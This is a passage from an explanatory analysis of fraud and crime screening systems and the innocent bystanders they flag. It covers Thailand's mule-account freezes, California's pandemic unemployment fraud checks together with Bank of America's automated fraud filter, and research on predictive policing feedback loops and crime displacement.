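The Pattaya News wrote that authorities had frozen over three million accounts by mid-September 2025. That figure predates the September freezes, so it doesn't show that they hit millions of people. The Nation's *Bank of Thailand to limit daily transfers to 50,000 baht* (2025), published on 19 August, gives it as the total as of July. It appears to be a running total of suspected mule accounts going back at least to 2024, and perhaps to March 2023. The Bangkok Post had reported almost 200,000 frozen accounts between March 2023 and April 2024.

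It also counts accounts rather than people. Vixio gives the number of each for the end of 2024. The Nation's report and Thairath Online's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) each give a second, much smaller figure that they also call accounts, but the ratios suggest that these are people.

| Total up to | Accounts | People | Accounts per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
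| End of 2024 | 1.75 million | 134,000 | 13 | Vixio |
| July 2025 | Over 3 million | Probably 177,000 | 17 | The Nation |
| March 2026 | 3.56 million | Probably 246,000 | 14 | Thairath Online |

Two other figures seem to conflict with these. The central bank's governor said in September 2025 that the bank had dealt with over 2.8 million mule accounts, but this may have been an older total. The Nation's *Over 135,000 mule accounts suspended, 869 suspects arrested this year* gives 582,548 accounts from November 2023 to March 2025, but that covers only the government's anti-scam centre, not accounts closed by banks and the anti-money-laundering office.

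There were far fewer suspensions in September, about 10,000 a week. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and released 11. Separately, the digital ministry said that more than 1,300 people had asked for their accounts to be unblocked and that 300 of them had supplied the necessary information. It had released about 10% of those 300, or around 30. The two groups of released accounts may overlap, so officials confirmed roughly 30 to 40 mistakes in that period.

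That figure surely undercounts the innocent people affected. About 1,000 of those who asked for help had not yet had a proper review. Officials said that most of the accounts they didn't release had a direct link to the money trail, but the account of an honest shop that unknowingly sold a fridge to a scammer would have one too. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025) quotes Daranee as saying that only 11 accounts were released immediately because of "verification limitations", which suggests that some of the others may have been innocent too.

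Applying the 10% rate to all suspensions would give about 1,000 mistakes a week. This is only a rough guess, because people who complain aren't a random sample. Khaosod English referred to thousands of innocent people but gave no count.

### New guidelines and a wider blacklist

The central bank's fraud guidelines took effect on 17 December 2025. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025), banks must classify customers by their risk of owning a mule account or falling victim to fraud, and keep the classifications up to date. They must monitor unusual transactions and may use AI to do it. They must also set clear deadlines for helping customers affected by fraud, and report to the central bank any incidents that cause widespread harm. The central bank had issued a draft in March 2025, so the guidelines weren't simply a response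 to the September outcry.

Proposals in 2026 would again make mistakes more harmful. In August the government was reviewing draft rules under which every bank would suspend all accounts of anyone the authorities identified as a mule and refuse to open new ones for that person. Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026) reports that banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had complained. A government spokeswoman admitted that this might affect innocent people, who could call a hotline to have their accounts checked.

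Freezing accounts before a complaint would rely more on prediction. The tracing rule starts from a reported theft, so even an honest shop on the trail has probably received stolen money. An earlier freeze may hit people whose money has nothing to do with a crime, but it could also stop stolen money before it reached any shops. Khaosod English's *DE Minister Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scammers* (2026) says the system would combine the fraud registry, banks' detection of suspicious behaviour and a database of people involved in online crime cases. Errors in any of the three could then spread to every bank.

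Scammers have also been recruiting children as money mules. The central bank responded with daily limits on payments from young people's accounts, due by October 2026, of 3,000 to 10,000 baht depending on age. By May, officials had linked more than 6,500 young people's accounts to mule activity, about 0.2% of the 3.56 million suspended accounts. The limits apply to every teenager in the age range, so nearly all of the people they restrict are bystanders. They are a clearer case of adaptation burdening bystanders than the shop freezes, because officials gave the new tactic as their reason for the limits. But the limits are much milder than freezing a shop's takings, and they may protect some teenagers from being used as mules.

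### Money for the victims

The best argument for freezing accounts quickly is that victims can lose a lot. The central bank counted 24,500 scam cases in June 2025, with losses of 2.8 billion baht, an average of about 114,000 baht ($3,500) per case. For many victims, a freeze is the only realistic chance of getting money back. In December 2025 police returned 500,000 baht to one victim after seizing money from a gang that supplied mule accounts, according to Thairath Online's *Phetkasem Police Seize Money from Chinese Gray Gang Supplying Fake Accounts* (2025). Holding an honest merchant's payment for four hours seems reasonable if it gives victims that chance.

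The national figures are less impressive. Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) reports that from October 2025 to June 2026 the authorities froze assets worth 3.6 billion baht. They also reported helping 862 victims and preventing just over 82 million baht in losses, about 2% of the amount frozen. Victims may have recovered more money since 12 August 2026, when they were due to be able to claim refunds without a court order. Neither these figures nor the government's announcements in May and August include the number of accounts frozen by mistake.

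It is also hard to say how much the freezes have reduced scams. The governor credited action against mule accounts with helping to reduce losses by 3.3 billion baht. But Thailand had also cut off electricity, fuel and internet access to border towns in Myanmar and Cambodia believed to house scam centres. The digital ministry credited that measure with a 20% drop in call-centre scam cases in February 2025 and an almost 30% drop in losses.

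Who bears the loss also depends on whose account is frozen. Money taken from a willing mule is returned to its owner at the criminals' expense. But if an honest shop has already delivered the goods, taking its payment shifts the loss from the victim to the shop, and the scammer keeps the goods. Freezing a shop's takings makes much more sense while it still has the goods, because it can cancel the sale.

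Anyone who disagrees with a refund decision has 30 days to challenge it in a civil court, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. Going to court might be worthwhile for someone trying to recover 169,000 baht, but hardly for someone trying to recover 860 baht.

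## Unemployment benefits and fraud screening in California

In California in 2020, criminals claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names, and the state tried to catch them by making claimants prove who they were. The operators in this case are the Employment Development Department, which runs the benefits, and Bank of America, which paid them out on prepaid debit cards. The adversaries are mostly impostors. The bystanders are unemployed people with honest claims and people who had never claimed anything but whose names the impostors used.

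### A new benefit with few checks

About 40,000 Californians normally claim unemployment benefits each week. In the first two months of the pandemic, an average of 500,000 a week did, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a brief by the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office. Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for self-employed people, who don't qualify for ordinary benefits. These claimants had no employer to confirm that they had lost work, and the state had no payroll records to compare with their claims. They could also backdate a claim to the start of the pandemic, so a first payment could be several thousand dollars.

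The department compared claimants' details with Social Security and driver's licence records, but a thief with a full set of somebody's real details could pass that check. According to officials cited by LAist (2021), criminals bought personal information on the dark web, filed claims with it, and collected the debit cards from the mailboxes of vacant homes.

The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) lists controls that the Employment Development Department (EDD) lacked. Until late July 2020, two employees went through daily lists of suspicious claims, often more than a thousand long, and stopped the payments by hand. The department didn't act on addresses with unusual numbers of claims until September, although one address had more than 1,700. It also didn't compare claims with prison records, which 35 states were doing by 2016.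 It later estimated that it had paid $810 million to about 45,000 claimants whose details matched those of prisoners.

From April to August 2020, the department suspended a safeguard that held back some payments until it had checked claimants' identities, because managers wrongly believed that other safeguards would stop the same payments. It paid over $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims whose owners it never identified, and $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners it later confirmed. The safeguard would have delayed both groups, so at least 55% of the claims it held up would have been genuine.

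The auditor found that $10.4 billion of the $111 billion paid between March and December 2020 went to claims for which the department couldn't confirm the claimant's identity. The Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021) described this amount as identified fraud, but the auditor noted that some claimants might have had legitimate reasons for not replying.

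By 2022 the state's estimate of suspected and confirmed fraud had risen to $20 billion, 94% of it in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). The remaining $1.3 billion was in ordinary state benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought that figure was much too high and that the true amount might be $100 million. Courthouse News Service later reported that the auditor believed the department could no longer reliably estimate its improper payments.

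### Why the claimant has to prove it

In the earlier example with two bell curves, adversaries who disguise themselves only move closer to the bystanders. A thief with somebody's real details can file a claim that is identical to an honest one on every detail the department can look up, so no threshold can separate the two. The department has to ask the claimant for something the thief doesn't have, such as a face that matches the driver's licence.

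The department has to question every claimant whose file looks like a thief's, including honest ones. The burden is heaviest for people who have trouble with documents, phones or English. Under the department's usual procedure, a claimant could already be asked for more papers if they gave a middle initial and their licence showed the full middle name.

People who had never claimed benefits could also have to prove their innocence. The auditor warned that they might receive tax forms for benefits they had never received, or demands to repay them. If they lost their jobs and applied for benefits, they might find that someone had already claimed in their name. The department's one staff position for handling fraud reports fell vacant in July 2020. Between April and October, the department responded to fewer than 2% of the reports people made online. By mid-December it had cleared the records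 of about 21,000 victims.

In autumn 2020 the department added ID.me, a private service that compares a photo or video of the applicant with their identity document. In strategic classification terms, this is a good kind of test because the real person can pass it much more easily than someone who has only bought their details. The Legislative Analyst's Office said it also helped honest claimants, because the department could process more claims automatically and send fewer to slow manual review.

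In early 2022 ID.me's chief executive admitted that the company had been comparing people's faces with large databases without its clients' knowledge. The Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to look for alternatives to ID.me that raised fewer concerns about privacy and racial bias.

Another measure put very little burden on anyone. In September 2020 the department stopped backdating PUA claims automatically, which removed the large first payment that had attracted impostors. Honest claimants who were owed money for earlier weeks had to request it separately. New PUA claims fell sharply, although the auditor couldn't establish that the change was the cause.

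### The suspension of 1.1 million claims

ID.me screened new applicants, but nearly 10 million people had filed claims before the screening began. In December 2020 the department hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to give each of those claims a fraud score. The department then stopped payment on the 1.1 million claims flagged by the scoring, without warning the claimants. They had to verify their identity through ID.me or lose their claims permanently.

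Early news reports gave larger numbers. CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* reported that the department had found 3.5 million potentially fraudulent claims, disqualified nearly 2 million of them and suspended 1.4 million. The Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reported that the department had told 1.1 million of the people with suspended claims to verify their identity, and gave the outcomes as of 18 February 2021.

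| Outcome by 18 February 2021 | People | Share of the 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 | 37% |
| Never opened the e-mail asking them to | 454,000 | 41% |
| Gave up or couldn't verify | 71,000 | 6% |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 | 6% |
| Started but hadn't finished | 10,000 | 1% |
| Not accounted for | 89,000 | 8% |

Eventually, 600,000 claims were confirmed as legitimate, so roughly 190,000 of those claimants must have verified their identity after 18 February, more than six weeks after the suspensions. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) says that restoring payments took several weeks, during which these people received no benefits.

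According to ABC10, the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested at the time that the department could have given people three weeks to verify their identities before it suspended their claims. Impostors would then have collected for three more weeks. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, that would have put up to about $500 million at risk on the 500,000 claims that nobody ever verified. Over the same three weeks, the suspensions held back about $600 million from the 600,000 legitimate claimants. Both figures are rough because they leave out federal supplements and assume that everyone was still drawing benefits. The department normally repays confirmed claimants for the weeks they missed and has little hope of recovering money from impostors, but an unemployed person can lose their home because a payment is late.

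### What the 55% measures

Bystanders made up 55% of the flagged claims (600,000 of 1.1 million). The false-positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate claims that were flagged, can't be calculated exactly because an unknown number of the 8.9 million claims that weren't suspended were fraudulent. It was at least about 6% (600,000 ÷ 9.5 million), provided that ID.me let few impostors through. This minimum assumes that all 8.9 million claims were legitimate and that none of the 500,000 claimants who never verified were honest. If either assumption is wrong, the rate was higher.

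Even as a share of flags, 55% is a minimum, because the department treated people who didn't respond as likely fraudsters. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many of them had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply. Some of the rest may have been thieves, but others may have gone back to work or given up after trying to send in their documents.

The ID.me check also covers only identity fraud. A person can use their real identity and still collect benefits while working, so "legitimate" here means only that the claimant's identity was real.

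### A filter that denied every cash-machine claim

People whose claims the state had approved could still lose access to their money at the bank. In September 2020, Bank of America sent the department a list of more than 309,000 card accounts that it considered fraudulent. The department agreed on about 271,000, added 73,000 of its own, and told the bank to freeze all 344,000. After a public outcry, the department asked the bank to unfreeze them all, but the bank refused, citing its legal duty to prevent fraud. An outside consultant judged that 72,000 of the accounts were at low risk of fraud, but by 10 December the department had verified only about 7,500 of the cardholders.

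In the same month, Bank of America changed how it handled reports of money stolen from cards. Federal law requires a bank to investigate such a report and puts the burden on the bank to show that the cardholder authorised the transaction. The bank had been comparing the place of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home and habits, checking cash-machine camera footage and contacting the cardholder. Reports surged over the summer. Some were of real thefts from the cards, which had magnetic stripes but no chips. But a dishonest cardholder could also withdraw money, report it stolen and collect a refund.

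According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), from 28 September 2020 the bank ran each report through an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank decided without further investigation that no error had occurred, and it usually also froze the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable."

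According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), any disputed cash-machine withdrawal triggered one of the filter's indicators, so the bank automatically denied every such claim, honest or not. The false-positive rate for these claims was therefore 100%. Honest cardholders could ask the bank to reconsider, but only after it had denied their claims, and often after it had cut off their benefits.

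The bank also applied the filter to reports it had already investigated and paid, and took back the refunds in more than 11,000 cases. It sent people with frozen accounts to the department to verify their identity, but in August the department had been resolving only 1% of incoming calls. Some people went months without benefits, and the bureau found that some with frozen accounts faced eviction or lost their cars. In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which cardholders could lift by verifying their identity with the bank itself. It stopped using the filter on 8 June 2021, when a court issued an injunction.

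The filter saved the bank the cost of investigating claims and paying refunds. A CalMatters analysis published in the Santa Monica Daily Press found that the unemployment cards brought in nearly half a billion dollars in revenue from March 2020 to December 2022, and that the bank passed about a third of it to the state. The bank told lawmakers that it still lost $178 million on the contract in 2020 because of card fraud and extra call-centre costs. Automatically denying fraud reports shifted some of those losses to cardholders.

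### Penalties, refunds and a trial still to come

On 14 July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it another $125 million the same day (*OCC Assesses $125 Million Civil Money Penalty Against Bank of America*, 2022), for a total of $225 million. The bureau found that the bank had acted unfairly by relying on the filter alone, and abusively by taking back refunds. By the bureau's count, the bank had denied about 188,000 reports from over 100,000 cardholders across its state programmes. The bank agreed to the bureau's order without admitting or denying the findings.

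The fines went to the government, but the bureau's order also required the bank to compensate cardholders. The bank had to pay them the value of the transactions it had wrongly refused to refund, plus a lump sum for the harm of losing access to their accounts. Cardholders with greater losses could apply to an independent administrator. The order set no total for this compensation. It also banned the bank from denying a report or freezing an unemployment card solely because of an automated filter.

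Cardholders also sued the bank. The federal court in San Diego certified five classes of claimants in June 2025, and in September an appeals court refused to hear the bank's challenge (Daily Journal, *9th Circuit denies Bank of America appeal in debit fraud class action*, 2025). In June 2026 the bank asked the court to break up the classes, citing new evidence of benefits fraud (Perera, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, 2026). If some class members were impostors, the court would have to distinguish them from the people they claimed to be, as the department and the bank had to in 2020.

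The bank also asked the judge to decide most of the case without a trial. American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* reports that the bank argued depositions of senior executives had produced no evidence of malice. The judge refused in August 2026. More than 100,000 Californians can now seek triple and punitive damages at trial, according to Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The judge found enough evidence for a trial on whether the bank acted with malice, but did not decide that question. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026) reports that a similar suit over Nevada's cards is also going ahead.

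### Poor screening before the fraudsters came

The department had long been sending about 40% of applications to manual identity checks. A team appointed by the governor in July 2020 found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged. Staff could process about 2,000 claims a day when the pandemic began, but 24,000 a day were arriving by early summer, and the backlog reached 1.7 million in September. Honest applicants would have waited months for their money even without identity theft, because the checks were slow and the number of claims had risen so sharply.

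The department also denied 3.4 million claims during the pandemic on the grounds that claimants hadn't followed its procedures. Nearly all of these denials involved identity documents that claimants hadn't sent or that staff hadn't processed. At the time, each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and 78% won. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 78% can't be applied to all 3.4 million. But appeal judges overturned about half of the department's decisions even before the pandemic, and from 2019 to 2021 they did so more than twice as often as judges in other states.

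Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud even though it faced no wave of identity theft. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, and often let it make findings of fraud without human review. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. It later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed about 93% of them.

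Fraud and bad design both contributed to the harm in California. Without the impostors, the department would have had little reason to score 10 million old claims, and the bank might have kept investigating reports one by one. But the fraud didn't make it necessary for the department to stop payments before asking people to verify their identities, or for the bank to treat every report of cash-machine theft as false. In 2022, the Legislative Analyst's Office recommended that the legislature refuse to pay for more scoring by Thomson Reuters, because the scoring had harmed several hundred thousand people with legitimate claims and ID.me had made it largely unnecessary.

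The case is also weaker evidence about adaptation than it first appears, because none of the official reports links a change in impostors' methods to a particular detector. Impostors flocked to PUA because it paid well and had few checks. Much of the harm in 2020 came from a huge increase in attacks and from officials who reacted late and then too broadly.

### Disability claims in doctors' names

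Fraudsters showed clearer signs of adapting after the California Employment Development Department tightened its checks. The department has said that they kept trying new tactics after it introduced its safeguards. The temporary federal benefits ended in September 2021, and in January 2022 the department said it had halted 345,000 disability claims linked to 27,000 suspicious doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California says most halted disability claims are fraudulent* (2022). A disability claim needs a doctor's certification, so the fraudsters had apparently begun to impersonate doctors as well as patients. The timing suggests that fraud moved from unemployment benefits to disability benefits, but it doesn't show that the same people were responsible.

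The department verified just 485 of the doctors and concluded that about 98% of the claims were likely fraudulent. That figure is the share of doctors it hadn't verified, and the share of fraudulent claims could differ because a real doctor may have many patients and a busy one may be slow to answer. The department said that only a small number of legitimate claimants were affected. Those claimants and their doctors had to prove their identities before the doctors could certify claims again.

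## Predictive policing and the movement of crime

Most predictive policing software flags places instead of people. It uses a police force's records of past crimes to pick a few small areas, which officers patrol when they have time to spare. The force is the operator, offenders are the adversaries, and the bystanders are the other people who live in or pass through a flagged area. Officers may stop or search these bystanders partly because of where they are.

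Arguments about predictive policing software often confuse adaptation with feedback. Offenders adapt if they notice the patrols and give up a crime or commit it somewhere else. Feedback occurs when patrols generate crime records that lead the software to send more patrols to the same place. This can happen even if everyone on a street behaves as before, because officers who spend more time there see more of what happens.

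### How a forecast directs patrols

PredPol, one of the best-known systems, treats crimes like earthquakes, which make further shocks nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the method. It divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and forecasts the number of crimes per day in each square:

forecast = μ + the sum of θω*e*^(−ω*s*) over past crimes in the square

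Here μ is the square's steady background rate and *s* is the number of days since a past crime. Each crime sets off θ more crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. If μ is 0.02, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday adds 0.018 to today's forecast, nearly doubling it. A week later, that addition has halved.

In Los Angeles, the software recalculated its forecasts every morning from the past year's records, and officers in each division got a map of the 20 squares with the highest forecasts. Because the number of squares is fixed, offenders who avoid the patrols can change which places the software flags but not how many.

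The software predicted where crimes would happen better than crime analysts did. In the Southwest division, on days when officers weren't using the software's map, 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars happened in its squares, which covered 1.3% of the division. A crime analyst's squares contained 2.1%. In two districts of Kent, in England, the software's squares contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, and an analyst's contained 6.8% and 4.0%.

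Even so, at least 99% of the software's flags were not followed by any of the types of crime it forecast. Over those 117 days in Southwest, it produced about 4,700 flags, counting day and night shifts separately, and only 46 crimes of those types happened in the flagged squares. That matters little if officers just drive past, but a lot if they treat everyone in the square as a suspect. The software also chose 62% of its squares in Southwest again 30 days later, on average, compared with 3% for the analyst, so many residents would have had extra patrols for weeks.

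### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. But using a national health survey and a model of the city's population, the researchers estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm's predictions followed the police records, so it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

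This bias was already in the records, so the algorithm would have been poor from its first day. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac simulated a year in which officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added these extra crimes to the data, and the algorithm became increasingly confident that most crime was in the areas it had already targeted, even though nobody in the simulation adapted. However, the 20% is an assumption, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study didn't use any forecasts PredPol had made for a police force.

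PredPol replied that it doesn't forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. She argued that records of other crimes are uneven too, since people in some neighbourhoods report more crime to the police than people in others. That is a good reason to distrust those records, but it doesn't make the feedback equally strong for every crime. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, while many drug offences enter the records only if an officer sees them.

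### A few rounds with an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this feedback with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. In their example, two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its district. Each morning the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the district on its label. If they find a crime, they add another ball for that district.

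Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district, every patrol finds a crime, and the first three draws happen to be A.

| Morning | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that police patrol A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Half the time, one district gets all of the first three patrols. If the police tossed a coin every morning instead, this would happen a quarter of the time. In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. So even though the two districts are identical, there is a one in five chance that one of them ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

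A longer history makes the urn vary less but preserves any initial bias. If the urn starts with 300 balls for A and 100 for B, A's share will probably stay close to 75%, and no one will ever be able to tell from the records that the districts are alike.

If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, even that small difference eventually pushes B's share of the patrols towards 100%. This can be extremely slow, though. If both neighbourhoods start with ten records, and ignoring luck, B would need more than 300 billion recorded crimes to reach 90% of the patrols. The process is much faster if old records disappear, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, in which each record had a 1% chance of vanishing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the neighbourhood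 with more drug use, even though it had only 56.7% of the combined total.

They propose correcting this by discarding some of the records. After finding a crime, the police draw a second ball, and add a ball for the district they patrolled only if the second ball belongs to the other district. With four balls for A and one for B, the police patrol A 80% of the time but keep only 20% of the crimes they find there. They patrol B 20% of the time and keep 80%. Each district then gains a ball on 16% of days, and the urn moves back towards an even split. A police force could filter its data like this without changing the software. In simulations of PredPol, the filtered version was still noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

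Reports from the public weaken the feedback considerably. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported crimes the same weight as crimes that patrols discovered, their urn model still settled on the wrong split. But under their formula, the busier Oakland neighbourhood would get about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct 56.7% than to the 100% it would get without the reports.

The correction relies on people in both districts reporting the same proportion of crimes, and on patrols finding crime in proportion to how much there is. The correction may not work if one neighbourhood distrusts the police and rarely calls them. It also only shows the police where crime is, so innocent people in the district with more crime will still see more patrols than people elsewhere.

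### The Los Angeles trial

The trial by Mohler and colleagues tested whether patrols based on the algorithm reduce crime. In three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, the algorithm and a human analyst each produced a map every day, and the officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked the same, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. They could choose what to do in the squares marked on the map.

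The researchers found that patrols using the software's map cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. They counted crime across whole divisions, so the total would still include a burglary that moved to a nearby street. On days with the analyst's map, the estimated reduction was 3.5%, which could have been due to chance.

These figures compare days when officers spent more time in the squares with days when they spent less, rather than simply comparing the two kinds of day. The random draw determined the map, but the time spent depended on how busy the officers were. Officers presumably have less time to patrol the squares on days with many burglaries, so some of the apparent effect of patrols on crime may have arisen because crime reduced patrols.

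Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to show that the software's map reduced crime by more than the analyst's. In Southwest, the share of crimes inside the software's squares fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers patrolled them. This may reflect deterrence, but the drop was from 46 crimes to 38 and could easily be chance.

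Two of the trial's seven researchers had co-founded PredPol, and five held stock in it. *What Works in American Policing*, a review by the US think tank R Street, says this conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the result. It also reports that the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime in a randomised trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana.

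If patrols deter crime, that deterrence should weaken the feedback, at least for crimes that victims report. Suppose patrols scare burglars away from a square. Its residents then report fewer burglaries, the forecast falls, and the patrols move elsewhere, which lets the burglars return. PredPol's formula doesn't account for where officers have been, and Mohler and colleagues suggest future models should.

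### Who got arrested

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to check whether the software had led to more arrests of minorities. They found no significant difference in the shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested on days with the software's map and days without it. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on days with the software's map.

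Officers made roughly twice as many arrests inside the flagged squares on software days as on analyst days. The software's squares also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. This suggests officers didn't arrest people more readily just because the software had flagged a place. But the forecasts used reports of burglary and vehicle crime, so the result doesn't contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug crime. The result also can't show the arrests were fair, because both maps could have led to equally biased arrests.

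The study provides even less evidence about innocent people. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and only 1.6% of these are arrests. Someone whom officers stopped, searched and let go wouldn't appear in the results. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that such stops increased, because a smaller share of stops would then have had to lead to arrest. But that share would fall if officers started stopping people in flagged squares on weaker grounds. Without a record of every stop, the trial can't show whether this happened.

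### Crime on the next street

Offenders who avoid a patrolled street may commit the same crime nearby, which criminologists call *displacement*. The largest test of displacement involved extra patrols but no forecasting algorithm. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city of Bogotá, Colombia, to randomly assign 1,919 stretches of street to extra patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. During the eight-month experiment, police time on the streets with extra patrols rose from about 92 minutes a day to 169.

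In an earlier manuscript, Blattman and colleagues (2019) estimated that the two measures had prevented about 100 reported crimes on the streets that received them. But they estimated that reported crime across the city had risen by about 800, or 2%, with property crimes rising by 990 and violent crimes falling by 177. None of these changes is statistically significant, so crime may not have risen at all. However, the difference between the changes in property and violent crime is significant, and the published paper rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

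The difference probably arises because a thief who sees a patrol still wants money and can walk to the next street, whereas somebody about to start a fight may calm down. According to *Micro Places*, a summary by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, the displaced crime appeared within 250 metres of the patrolled streets.

Displacement harms crime victims, not people whom the police wrongly suspect. It could also lead to more false positives if the police followed offenders to the new streets and began stopping people there. The Bogotá experiment can't show whether this happens, because police kept the extra patrols on the streets they had chosen at the start.

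Most studies have found less displacement. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests of *hot spots policing*, which concentrates police on small areas with a lot of crime. Noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder were reported in 62 of the tests. Forty-six tests measured displacement, and overall crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding area than to rise. Many crimes may depend on a particular place or a passing opportunity, so offenders who miss their chance don't necessarily look for another.

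The average effect in the review was small, and even smaller in randomised trials. But *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* (2026), a chapter in a book edited by the criminologist David Weisburd, argues that the usual statistical measure understates the benefit. It finds a 16% reduction in crime using a measure based on relative changes in crime counts.

Blattman and colleagues doubt that earlier studies could have detected the kind of displacement they found in Bogotá. The median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked for displaced crime only one or two blocks away. In Bogotá, the best estimate works out to about one displaced crime for every 85 nearby streets over eight months. A small trial would almost certainly miss an effect of that size, even though it adds up across a city.

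Displacement also seems to depend on how determined the offenders are. Blattman and colleagues cite research in Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after enforcement increased, and an experiment in India, where drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. The researchers in India attributed their results to drivers learning where the checkpoints were, according to *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, a guide from the research network EGAP.

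| Study | Tested an algorithm? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mohler and colleagues, Los Angeles | Yes, against a human analyst | 7.4% less crime at average patrol levels, not clearly better than the analyst |
| Brantingham and colleagues, same trial | Yes, against a human analyst | No significant difference in arrests by ethnicity |
| RAND's Shreveport trial, in R Street's review | Yes | No meaningful drop in property crime |
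| Blattman and colleagues, Bogotá | No, extra patrols and municipal services | No significant citywide change, with signs that property crime moved nearby |
| Braga and colleagues, review of 78 tests | Mostly no, extra patrols and other policing | Small reductions, with benefits more likely to spread than crime to move |

According to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, seven of the reviewed studies looked at relations between police and communities and found little sign of harm. This offers some reassurance about bystanders, but a neighbourhood can approve of extra patrols overall even if officers repeatedly search a few of its innocent residents.

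### Searching people by group

Some police forces make forecasts about people. In late 2013 a police commander in Chicago visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old black man, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac write that he hadn't committed any crimes and had no violent record. The police had put him on a "heat list" of about 400 people they forecast might become involved in violent crime.

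A much older method is to search members of one group more often because the police believe they offend more. The economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd defended this logic in 2001 with a model of police searching cars for drugs. In the model, officers who want to find as many offenders as possible search whichever group yields more finds per search. Members of that group then carry drugs less often, until a search of either group is equally likely to succeed. Equal success rates therefore suggest that officers are trying to find drugs rather than acting on prejudice, even if they search one group far more often.

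The law professor Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that finding more offenders doesn't necessarily reduce crime. If police search one group more often, they usually have less time for everyone else, who can then offend with less risk of being caught. The effect on crime depends on each group's *elasticity*, or how strongly its offending responds to a change in policing.

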